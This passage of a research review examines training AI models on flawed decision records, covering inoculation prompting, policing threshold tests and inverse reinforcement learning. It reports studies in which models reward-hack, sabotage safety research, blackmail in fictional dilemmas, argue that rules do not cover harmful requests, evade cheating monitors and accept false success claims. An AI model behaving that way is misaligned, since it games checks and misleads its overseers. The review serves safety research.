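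However, the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be because their instruction described general malice rather than the specific habit of writing insecure code. An institution worried about unlawful stops would need an instruction that specifically targets unlawful stops.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did target the habit in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained small models on four kinds of data, each teaching something useful and something unwanted, and compared several instructions for each. The table shows the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the habit before training and how strongly it suppressed the habit afterwards. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

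| Training data | Unwanted habit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Programming solutions | Writing code that works only for the visible test | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience | 0.90 |
| Mathematics tutoring | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Online arguments | Insulting the other person | 0.69 |

These correlations fit the explanation that Tan and colleagues propose, which is that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising and so leaves less for training to change. A simplified model shows how this could work. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the bad behaviour in a training example, and write it as *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* is a score that training can raise. Training increases ln *p*, and its push on the score is:

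d(ln p) / dz = 1 − p

If *p* is 0.02 under an ordinary prompt, the push is 0.98. If the instruction raises *p* to 0.90, the push falls to 0.10. Training then does little to make the model more inclined towards the behaviour in general, because the instruction already makes it likely.

To test this explanation, Tan and colleagues tried an instruction that closely resembled a working one but did not mention the flaws in the code. It had no protective effect. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and telling the model that it was Bob then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well with a character who used capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

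The restaurant review experiment is the closest of these to a biased decision record. Wichers and colleagues selected training reviews so that all those mentioning ambience had high ratings and all the others had low ones, much as a hiring file might link good outcomes to one group. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. The best instruction, which told the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience, recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed data. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food, did much worse.

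A developer therefore has to know what the bias is before inoculating against it. Someone who knew that officers stopped people on less evidence in one district could say so in each training example, but a developer might not be able to tell this from the forms alone. The effect of the wording is also hard to predict. In the tutoring experiment, changing "behave as if" to "respond as if" made an instruction much less effective. Adding the instructions to data without the bad habit did not significantly reduce performance on the main tasks, which is useful because most real files mix good decisions with bad ones.

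Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used the method in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in programming environments where cheating could earn the reward. The models learned to cheat and then misbehaved more broadly, for example by sabotaging safety research. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inoculation Adapters* that when the prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%.

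Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this pattern with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. With an instruction that permitted cheating, the model cheated but scored about the same on misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. But they note that another team's replication on different models found no measurable benefit.

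### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation sometimes ties bad behaviour to certain prompts instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues reran the control in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, this time with GPT-4.1. The model almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training messages, by mentioning a class and a legitimate purpose, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. The rate for GPT-4o on the reworded questions was only 0.3%, so the result depends on the model.

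They found the same weakness in inoculated models. After training with an instruction that described the assistant as malicious, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under several harmless instructions, including one to be truthful. In another experiment, they trained it to adopt the identity of a notorious dictator in response to an unusual format. Inoculation mostly suppressed this when the model had no other instruction, but the inoculation instruction brought the identity back almost every time. An instruction with the opposite meaning also brought it back in some models.

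Part of the problem may be that the model was learning from text it had not written. When GPT-4.1 learned from wrong answers that it had produced itself under the inoculation instruction, repeating that instruction later led to misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with about 22% when another model had written the answers. Institutional records are entirely other people's writing, so they resemble the case with the higher rate.

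Good examples in the training data can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o seemed well behaved on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when it had to answer in a code template. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 good conversations worked much better, with misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time under the template.

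New York's stop records are a mixture of this kind. It is unknown whether training on the unlawful stops in them would cause broad misalignment. If it did, a developer who tested the model only on general questions could miss it, and would need test questions that look like the stop forms.

Riché and colleagues propose replacing the instruction with a small set of extra parameters that already produces the bad behaviour. Developers attach these parameters during training and discard them afterwards. In their tests, this method created far fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. It also worked for behaviour that no instruction could bring out, such as hate speech that a model refuses to write. Their estimates of its overall advantage are too uncertain for firm conclusions.

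### Teaching the excuse in advance

Adding an instruction to every example is impractical if someone else controls the later training. Two teams therefore tried to teach the excuse earlier, during midtraining, which comes between a model's general training and its training as an assistant.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this, as it spoke favourably of reward hacking when asked, held that view when challenged and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. Its average misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between reward hacking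 and bad character.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success with a made-up tag. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave unsafely for research purposes when this tag is present, but behave normally otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the tag in every prompt, and tested it without the tag.

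The tagged model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model given the same prompts that had never seen the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. The tag did not help without the documents, so the model must have been using the meaning it had learned for the tag. The protection was partial. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further, prompts similar to the training ones brought some of the misalignment back, and the results did not replicate reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

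A police department's manual might similarly describe a questionable practice as acceptable. Jose and Stastny's result gives reason to doubt that training on the manual would make examples of the practice harmless to train on, even if the model could recite the manual's position perfectly. O'Brien and colleagues' tag worked better, but it marked each bad example as bad behaviour, which an official justification does not do.

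### Justifications that the model learns to write

All these excuses were in the prompt or in earlier documents. The stated reason in a decision record could also be part of the answer that the model learns to produce, and this changes what training rewards. Let *x* be the facts of a case, *a* the bad action, *e* an excuse in the prompt and *j* a justification written after the action. With the excuse in the prompt, training increases:

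ln π(a | x, e)

With the justification in the answer, it increases:

ln π(a | x) + ln π(j | x, a)

The first expression contains only the probability of the action when the excuse is present. The second contains the probability of the action given the facts alone, as it would if the record had no reason in it, plus a term for defending the action. If the model writes the justification before it acts, the sum becomes ln π(j | x) + ln π(a | x, j), and the model learns to supply its own excuse and then act on it. Moving "furtive movement" from the model's input to its output therefore changes what the model is trained to do, even though every form is the same.

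The best evidence on the effect of including reasons in the answer comes from training on examples of good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down very similar temptations, but this only reduced the rate to 15%.

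They then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still turned down every temptation, but now tended to explain its decision in terms of its values. These explanations were in the answer to the user, not in hidden reasoning. Training on the new answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

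A much smaller and quite different dataset, in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas of their own, worked as well. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the company's published principles, the trained model's misalignment rate was 19%, close to its rate before training.

Explanations seem to have mattered more here than actions, but the experiment did not isolate their effect, because the added instruction and the rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways. The tests also covered only Anthropic's models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect these methods to prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it.

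In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) came close to testing what happens when models are trained on good actions paired with bad reasoning. They had GPT-4o mini solve programming problems under a prompt that encouraged cheating, removed every solution that cheated, and trained models on the remaining honest solutions without the prompt. This made GPT-4o cheat more. Half of the written reasoning in the training examples mentioned the test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass them.

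GPT-4.1 often cheated before this training and cheated less afterwards, but still more than after training on ordinary honest solutions. The dataset had only 146 examples, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed with a commenter that they should also train on the solutions without the reasoning to show how much the reasoning mattered. If the reasoning caused the extra cheating, removing bad decisions from a file would not be enough, because a model could still learn some of the same habits from the reasons attached to the good ones.

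### Arguing that the rule does not apply

A model can also produce excuses that nobody taught it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution of five rules, including rules to be honest and to avoid harm. They then rewarded both this model and the original for answering harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems.

The constitution slowed the change but did not prevent it. Halfway through, the models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end the rates were about equal, but in 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models had first argued that their rules did not cover the request. The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification at all.

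Training rewarded the models for helpful answers, not for finding exceptions to the rules. A plausible explanation is that the models kept checking their rules but learned that they had to conclude the request was allowed. Some of the gap may arise simply because models trained on a constitution discuss rules more often. In either case, the result resembles the paperwork for an unlawful stop, where the officer accepts the legal standard and writes that the person met it.

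Khursheed and colleagues also varied the reasons given for the rules. One constitution gave no reasons, another said the model had to follow the rules because the document assigned them, and the third based them on American interests. These differences had little effect on how often the models gave harmful answers or argued their way around the rules. Li and colleagues had earlier found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret them, but they did not then reward the models for breaking the rules.

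The experiment used one fairly small model, with a single round of training for each constitution. National interest is also an odd reason to avoid harm, and a better reason might have lasted longer. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues' success with good reasons may not last through later training on records that reward the opposite conduct.

Anyone who reads the model's reasoning can at least see excuses of this kind. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for cheating on programming tasks and used other AI models as monitors to detect it. On one of the two sets of test problems, the monitors caught less of the cheating by the constitution-trained models than by the original, apparently because the constitution-trained models cheated on problems where cheating was harder to spot.

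### Acting on false records of success

A model may also accept a false record that it did not help justify. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that choose an AI agent's next step from a fixed list. The model sees a log of the agent's past actions and a description of the current situation. In one example, the goal was to turn on Wi-Fi. The log recorded that the agent had tapped the switch and succeeded, but the screen still showed Wi-Fi as off. The model decided the task was complete.

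They built 1,235 sets of matched cases from phone tasks, a text-based household simulation and a simulated online shop. Each set contained five versions of the same moment:

| Did the step work? | Action in the log? | Success claim in the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No, not attempted | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |

Comparing two versions isolates one influence on the model. If *p* is the probability that the model treats the step as done, the effect of a false claim is:

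Δ = ln p(failed step, action and claim in log) − ln p(failed step, action in log)

For a model called decider-4b on the phone tasks, this effect was 0.80, so the claim multiplied the probability by about 2.2. Logging the attempt tripled the probability, while whether the step had worked changed it by only about 5%. In all 12 combinations of four models and three kinds of task, either the logged action or the claim had a larger average effect than the real outcome.

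When a step had failed but the log claimed success, the models went ahead in 53% to 100% of cases:

| Model | Phone tasks | Household simulation | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Kev-4B | 96% | 80% | 53% |
| decider-12b | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| Jev | 88% | 95% | 99% |

The researchers wrote these false claims themselves, but language models produce them too. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed a model the screen before and after each of 200 failed steps on a phone, and asked it to summarize each step critically. The model reported that 39% of the steps had succeeded. Three of the decision models then declared the task complete in 77–94% of cases when the summary was false, and in 26–48% when it was accurate.

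The models often had the evidence they needed. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to detect whether a step had worked, and tested it on cases where the log always claimed success. Given one successful and one failed phone step, the probe identified the successful one 74–79% of the time, compared with only 51–61% for the models' own outputs. The researchers also swapped internal values between matched cases and found that the evidence from the screen reached the point of decision about halfway through the model's layers, but the log had more influence in the last layers.

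In the household simulation and the shop, the probes were perfect, but so was a classifier that read only the input text, which makes the result less impressive. The phone results are stronger because a text-only classifier did little better than chance there. They show that information about the failure was present inside the model, but not that the model knew about the failure and ignored it.

The researchers used the probe to block decisions that the evidence did not support. In tests where they deliberately made some steps fail, blocking these decisions raised the share of tasks that agents completed by 18.7 percentage points in the household simulation and by about 5 points in each of the other two settings. The probe needed labelled examples from the agent it would check. A hospital or police department would likewise need cases where someone had established what really happened.

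### The missing experiment on official records

A brief search found no experiment that trains a model on official justifications for known misconduct and then tests its behaviour. The closest work uses similar records for other purposes. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability in UK Police Incident Logs* (2026) trains models to flag signs that people were vulnerable. *LAPIS* (2024) trains small models to assess a hypothesis in a criminal investigation and write a supporting rationale, not to defend an officer's past decision. The work on Arabic court cases described earlier does train a model to write official reasons, but it does not separate sound judgments from bad ones.

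The existing experiments therefore apply to real records only by analogy. The most important difference is that an inoculation instruction openly asks for bad behaviour, whereas an official justification presents the behaviour as good. Putting the justification in the prompt might still make the action less surprising, so that the model learns less from it. But in the invented set of stops, the clone that received the "furtive movement" box learned to make a stop whenever someone had ticked it. If inoculation works by tying a behaviour to a phrase, it would offer little protection in a police department where officers write that phrase every day.

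The false logs in *Claim Laundering* resemble official findings more closely, because they record that something went well when it did not. However, the models read those logs when making a decision and were not trained on them. The same is true of the clinical notes that swayed models towards less intensive treatment.

A proper test would start with stops that an outside reviewer had judged unlawful, and lawful ones for comparison. One copy of a model would learn from the facts and the action alone, a second would have the officer's reason in its prompt, a third would learn to write that reason, and a fourth would have an accurate note in its prompt that the stop was unlawful. All four would then advise on new encounters, some described with the officers' usual phrases and some without. The number of cases need not be an obstacle, because in half a year New York's audit unit judged about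 twice as many stops unlawful as there were examples in Azarbal and colleagues' dataset.

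## Inferring goals from intensive-care and police-search decisions

A developer who does not want a model to repeat officers' decisions could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the officers' goals from the records, then build a system that pursues those goals more reliably. This approach depends on the officers having had acceptable goals, and on the learner being able to tell those goals apart from the officers' mistakes.

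### The reward behind the invented stops

In the invented set of stops, officers stopped 70% of the people who gave no grounds in district A and 5% of those in district B. Let the reward for letting someone go be 0 and the reward for a stop be *r*. For noisily rational officers, whose reliability is *β*, the reward that fits a given stop rate is:

r = (1/β) × ln[P(stop) / (1 − P(stop))]

With *β* = 1, the reward for stopping someone without grounds is ln(0.7/0.3), or about +0.85, in district A and ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94, in district B. Officers apparently wanted to make groundless stops in district A and avoid them in district B.

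A system that pursued this reward would behave worse than the officers. A clone stops 70% of the people in district A whom there are no grounds to stop. A system that always picks the better-rewarded action stops all 400 of them, and makes no groundless stops in B. Across both districts, that makes 400 groundless stops instead of 300. A different positive *β* would rescale both rewards without changing their signs, so the system would make the same choices.

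Suppose the developer adds the "furtive movement" box, which matches the officers' action in every case. A reward of +5 for stopping people whose box is ticked and −5 for stopping anyone else fits the file almost perfectly, with a training sum of about −7, compared with −324 without the box. This reward doesn't depend on district, so the same 300 groundless stops look like lawful responses to suspicious movement, and the difference between the districts looks like a difference in how their residents behave.

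The inferred goals could be wrong even without the box. Suppose officers in both districts value finding a weapon at 10 and count each stop as a loss of 3. They believe that, among people they have no grounds to stop, 38% in A and 0.6% in B carry a weapon. Stopping such a person is then worth 10 × 0.38 − 3, or about 0.8, in A and about −2.9 in B. These officers have the same goals in both districts and a badly mistaken belief about one of them, but they make the same stops as officers who want to stop people in A.

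### Doctors' goals and doctors' beliefs

The same ambiguity arises in hospitals. Jarrett and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez on using IRL to infer clinicians' goals when treating low blood pressure in intensive care. Suppose doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, give a drug to 80% of younger patients and 60% of older ones with the same blood pressure. The formula above gives rewards of about 1.39 and 0.41. The doctors may care less about older patients, or they may think the drug is less likely to help them. They may also be following patients' wishes that were not recorded in the chart.

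Jarrett and colleagues propose inverse decision modelling, which lets an analyst fix some of these unknowns and infer the others. The analyst might state what doctors should be aiming for, then infer how their decisions depart from it. Jarrett and colleagues inferred three traits. Flexibility is how freely a doctor departs from a default choice to get a better result. Optimism is how far the doctor's picture of the world leans towards favourable possibilities. Adaptivity is how readily the doctor's beliefs change with new evidence.

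The first experiment used simulated doctors, who had to decide whether a patient was ill. Half the patients were ill, and each test was right 70% of the time. Each test used up 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10 and a wrong one lost 36. Two positive tests raise the chance of illness to about 84%, and a third raises it to about 93%. Diagnosing illness earns about 2.9 points on average after two positive tests and 6.6 after three, so testing again before diagnosing can raise a doctor's expected score.

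A neutral simulated doctor waited for the third test. Two biased doctors stopped after the second, one because it overreacted to test results and the other because it had a lower threshold for deciding. Ordinary IRL attributed both early stops to a weaker dislike of wrong diagnoses. For the first doctor, it estimated the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 2.7 times the reward for a correct one, and for the second, 2.6 times. The true ratio was 3.6. The two estimates were too close to tell the doctors apart, but inverse decision modelling distinguished them when the rewards were fixed at their true values.

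For a real case, Jarrett and colleagues studied decisions about whether to order an MRI scan, using six-monthly records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They deducted 1 point for each scan and gave 2.5 points for becoming more than 90% certain of the patient's condition. Larger values of their optimism parameter are closer to neutral. The value was 3.86 for all patients, 602 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75.

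The last three numbers look very different but are nearly equivalent, because their reciprocals are all below 0.002. A reciprocal of 0 is neutral, and the reciprocal for all patients is 0.26. Doctors therefore seemed somewhat optimistic overall and almost exactly neutral about each of these three groups.

It is hard to know whether this is true of the doctors. In simulation, the method could recover traits that the researchers had set. For the real records, they checked that the results agreed with medical knowledge about who is at risk of dementia, which is a weak test because many explanations would agree with it. The result also depends on the chosen payoffs, and a research study's protocol may have determined when some patients had scans. Jarrett and colleagues offer an "as-if" interpretation and do not claim to describe what clinicians think. The interpretation can help an auditor find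 decisions worth asking about.

### How much evidence officers required

Police searches offer a better check because the record shows whether the officer found anything. Researchers often compare hit rates, the share of searches that find drugs, weapons or other contraband. If searches of Black drivers succeed less often than searches of white drivers, officers may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

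A hit rate is an average over everyone searched, but an officer's standard concerns the least suspicious person the officer would still search. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, although they apply the same standard to both.

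The error can also hide discrimination or reverse its apparent direction. In another example, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. These rates fit search thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which means officers search red drivers on less suspicion. But if suspicion varies more among blue drivers, the rates fit thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue equally well, and blue drivers face the lower standard.

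Simoiu and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the thresholds themselves. In their threshold test, an officer who stops a driver sees evidence that amounts to a probability *p* of contraband. The officer searches if *p* is at least *t*, a threshold that depends on the driver's race and the police department. A search then succeeds with probability *p*, which gives:

search rate = P(p ≥ t)

hit rate = average of p among drivers with p ≥ t

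Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (the threshold and the mean and spread of *p*) but only two observed rates. With four racial groups and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 rates. Simoiu and colleagues reduced the unknowns to 606 by assuming that the mean and spread each combine one contribution from race with one from the department.

The test covered 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. The last column comes from a rerun that counted only searches where the officer had recorded probable cause, a higher legal standard than reasonable suspicion.

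| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Inferred threshold (95% interval) | Threshold, probable-cause searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) | 40% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) | 8% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) | 21% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) | 38% |

White and Black drivers have similar hit rates, but the inferred threshold for Black drivers is about half that for white drivers. For Asian drivers, the lower hit rate suggests discrimination, while the threshold suggests little or none.

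An officer's search threshold implies a reward for finding contraband. If an officer searches whenever the expected reward exceeds the penalty the officer places on searching, a 15% threshold means that a find is worth about 7 times that penalty, and a 7% threshold means about 14 times. By applying the lower threshold to Black drivers, officers acted as if finding contraband on them were worth twice as much, or as if searching them carried half the penalty.

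In Raleigh, the two methods gave opposite answers. Searches of Black drivers succeeded 16% of the time and searches of white drivers 13%, which would suggest discrimination against white drivers. But the inferred thresholds were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that Black drivers may more often have had contraband in plain view, because stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search for which the officer had recorded seeing suspected contraband. Such searches succeeded 52% of the time in the full dataset, so the stated reason was informative. But an officer could also have chosen that reason after finding something, as may have happened with "suspicious object" in New York.

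### Objections to the threshold test

The fitted model reproduced the search rates almost exactly and the hit rates to within about 3 percentage points. This close fit cannot confirm the thresholds, since different thresholds can produce the same rates. More persuasively, when Simoiu and colleagues replaced race with the day of the week or the season, the thresholds hardly differed between days or seasons, as one would expect. The racial gaps also persisted when they analysed the data separately by year, time of day, age and gender, and when they simulated officers whose thresholds varied from stop to stop.

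The paper lists substantial limitations. Officers may search on less evidence when they suspect a more serious offence, but the data did not include the suspected offence. Standards may also vary between neighbourhoods within one department, for instance if searches take less time where there are many police. If Black drivers are stopped more often in those neighbourhoods, the test could wrongly indicate discrimination.

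The threshold is also hard to interpret because it applies to the true chance of contraband, which the officer can only guess. If an officer searches any driver who seems to have at least a 15% chance of carrying contraband, but believes Black drivers are twice as likely to carry it as they really are, the test would estimate a threshold of about 7.5% for them. It would give nearly the same result for an officer who judged the chances correctly and knowingly applied a lower standard to Black drivers. Both officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, but only the second has a different goal.

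The probable-cause rerun addresses the objection that some searches, such as a frisk for weapons, legally require less evidence. But it also makes the analysis depend on the officers' own account of their grounds. If officers wrote "probable cause" more readily after weak searches of Black drivers, this could explain some of the wider gap between 40% and 8%. Simoiu and colleagues could spot errors in the recorded times because officers logged 4.7% of stops at exactly midnight and only 0.2% at 11 p.m., and they left the midnight stops out of their comparison by time of day. False grounds for a search would not produce a similar spike in the data.

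Researchers have since used the test widely. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) applied it to stops across the United States. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) introduced a version that runs more than a hundred times faster. This version can handle larger datasets, but its results still depend on an assumption about how officers use evidence to decide whether to search.

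### Behaviour without assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer without any such assumption. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. Let *p* now stand for the planner, *R* for the reward and π for the behaviour. A learner who already knows the behaviour perfectly is looking for a pair that satisfies:

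p(R) = π

Any reward fits the observed behaviour when paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Observation alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. Observing the person in more situations does not help, because such a planner exists for those situations too.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

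| Planner | Reward | Meaning for the officers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | They want nothing and act as they do regardless |
| Picks the highest reward | 1 for whatever they actually do, 0 for anything else | They want exactly what they do |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 for whatever they actually do, 0 for anything else | They always do what they least want |

Each of these explanations needs only a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines. Any other correct explanation must also generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to specify each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. Their results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived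 one could make any explanation short.

A realistic explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner seeks the worst outcome. In the invented stops, rewards of −0.85 in district A and +2.94 in B fit just as well as the original ones if *β* is −1. People would reject the idea that officers reliably do the opposite of what they want because of what they already know about each other, not because of anything in the stops.

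This matters more for misconduct than the absurd examples suggest, because prejudice, a mistaken belief about district A and pressure to make more stops are all plausible explanations of the same file. Preferring short programs is not a reliable way to choose between them.

### A slightly wrong picture of the demonstrator

In practice, developers do make an assumption, usually noisy rationality, and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a way to test that hope mathematically. The learner assumes that demonstrators turn rewards into behaviour by a rule *f*, when they really use a rule *g*. If the true reward is *R\**, the learner ends up with a reward *R′* for which:

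f(R′) = g(R*)

The wrong rule is harmless if *R′* always ranks courses of action in the same order as *R\**. An incorrect but positive *β* is harmless for the invented stops because it only rescales the rewards. A mistake about officers' beliefs can change the ranking, because it can make a wish to find weapons look like a wish to stop people in district A.

That framework treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it cannot distinguish a small error from a large one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds a measure of the distance between two rewards, which is 0 when both rank all courses of action identically. Skalse and Abate conclude that a very mild error in the assumed rule can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

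For example, an officer who slightly dislikes groundless stops might make them 48% of the time, which corresponds to a reward of −0.08. If mild pressure from a supervisor raises the rate to 52%, a learner that doesn't model the pressure infers a reward of +0.08. The behaviour has barely changed, but the inferred reward reverses the ranking of the two actions, which is the largest possible error on this scale.

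More data does not solve the problem, because it only makes the learner more certain of the same number, whether or not officers wanted the groundless stops. With 400 people in district A whom officers had no grounds to stop, the 95% interval around the reward of +0.85 runs from about 0.63 to 1.06. With 40,000, it would run from 0.83 to 0.87.

An appendix to the later paper *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more general result, for demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the goal, or more or less random than the learner assumes. The upper limit on the learner's error has two parts. One shrinks with more demonstrations. The other reflects how far the demonstrators fall short of the true goal, and the paper concludes that "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

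This second part can be small. If the assumed randomness is the only thing wrong, the upper limit on this part grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 50% mismatch allows 25 times as much error as a 10% one. That sounds more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's conclusion, partly because it measures how much worse decisions get when they are based on the wrong reward. Confusing −0.08 with +0.08 makes each decision only slightly worse. The result also assumes that some reward close to the true one explains the behaviour exactly. If the true goal is lawful policing, a department that stops 70% of the people it has no grounds to stop in one district does not meet that condition.

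### Whether the recorded facts are true

All of these results take for granted that the learner knows what situation each demonstrator faced. With a decision record, the learner knows only what someone wrote. Let *s* be the true situation, *a* the action and *ŝ* the situation as recorded. The probability of an entry is:

P(a, ŝ | s) = P(a | s) × P(ŝ | s, a)

The first factor contains the officer's goals and biases, and the second describes how the officer fills in the form. IRL normally assumes that *ŝ* equals *s*, so the second factor drops out. When an officer rationalizes misconduct, what they write depends on what they did.

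The 500 invented forms fit at least two accounts. In one, 300 people without other grounds moved suspiciously, and officers stopped only people who did so. In the other, none of them moved suspiciously, and officers ticked the box after every stop. The forms are equally probable under both accounts, so collecting more forms like them cannot favour either one. A learner who is unsure about goals and biases must also be unsure about the facts.

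A written reason for an action may not reveal the thinking behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar problem with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and must call or fold. She may call to win money, or because she wants to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win and believes that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her action is the same either way. Reading the program in her head could reveal her motive, if one version estimated the strength of the cards and the other judged Bob's behaviour. This works only if the labels inside the program mean what they seem to mean. "Furtive movement" in a police record is also a label, and the officer who writes it has an interest in how others read it.

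### Assumptions and trusted data

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set. One method they describe as promising starts from noisy rationality and then adapts the assumed planner to a demonstrator who is systematically irrational.

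*Inferring Transferable Rewards* cites proofs that observing demonstrators who fit the noisy-rationality model in two sufficiently different environments can identify their reward, apart from an added constant. Fixing the reward, as Jarrett and colleagues did, is a stronger assumption, but it may be reasonable for policing. The law already forbids groundless stops, so an auditor doesn't need to infer from past stops whether officers should make them.

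Reviewers can use trusted data to check whether the facts are true. Suppose they watched footage of all 400 groundless people in district A, including those whom officers let go, and saw suspicious movement in 40 of them. If officers stopped all 40, they also stopped 240 of the remaining 360. The reward for stopping someone with neither grounds nor suspicious movement would be ln(240/120), or about +0.69, so the box would explain few of the stops. If the reviewers had instead seen suspicious movement in all 280 people whom officers stopped and in nobody else, the footage would support the officers' account. A random sample could give a similar answer with less footage to review, provided that it included people who were not stopped.

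Footage would still not show whether officers expected to find weapons. Evidence on that has to come from a change that affects their incentives but not their beliefs. New York's order of March 2013 may have been such a change, because it added scrutiny but no new information about who was armed. A learner with only the forms from before the order could have attributed the weak stops to sincere but mistaken suspicion. The immediate rise in the hit rate after the order makes that explanation less likely.

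## Tests of imitation methods built for flawed demonstrators

Methods for learning from people who make mistakes need some idea of what a good decision looks like, because behaviour alone can't separate people's goals from their biases. Some methods infer this from patterns in the demonstrations, for example by treating the most common choice as the right one. Others need a person to supply it, such as by ranking the demonstrators or stating the most that each one could have fallen short.

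The tests below use games, simulated robots, made-up facts and simple practical tasks, where researchers know the right answer. None use institutional records, so each method is also checked here against the same invented set of stops. In that set, officers made 280 groundless stops among 400 people in district A and 20 among 400 people in district B.

### Copying the most common action

A clone normally reproduces people's choices at the rate at which they made them. A developer can make it favour the most common choice by lowering a setting called temperature. If the clone gives action *a* a probability of *p*(*a*), then at temperature *τ* it usually picks that action with probability:

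p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σₐ′ p(a′)^(1/τ)

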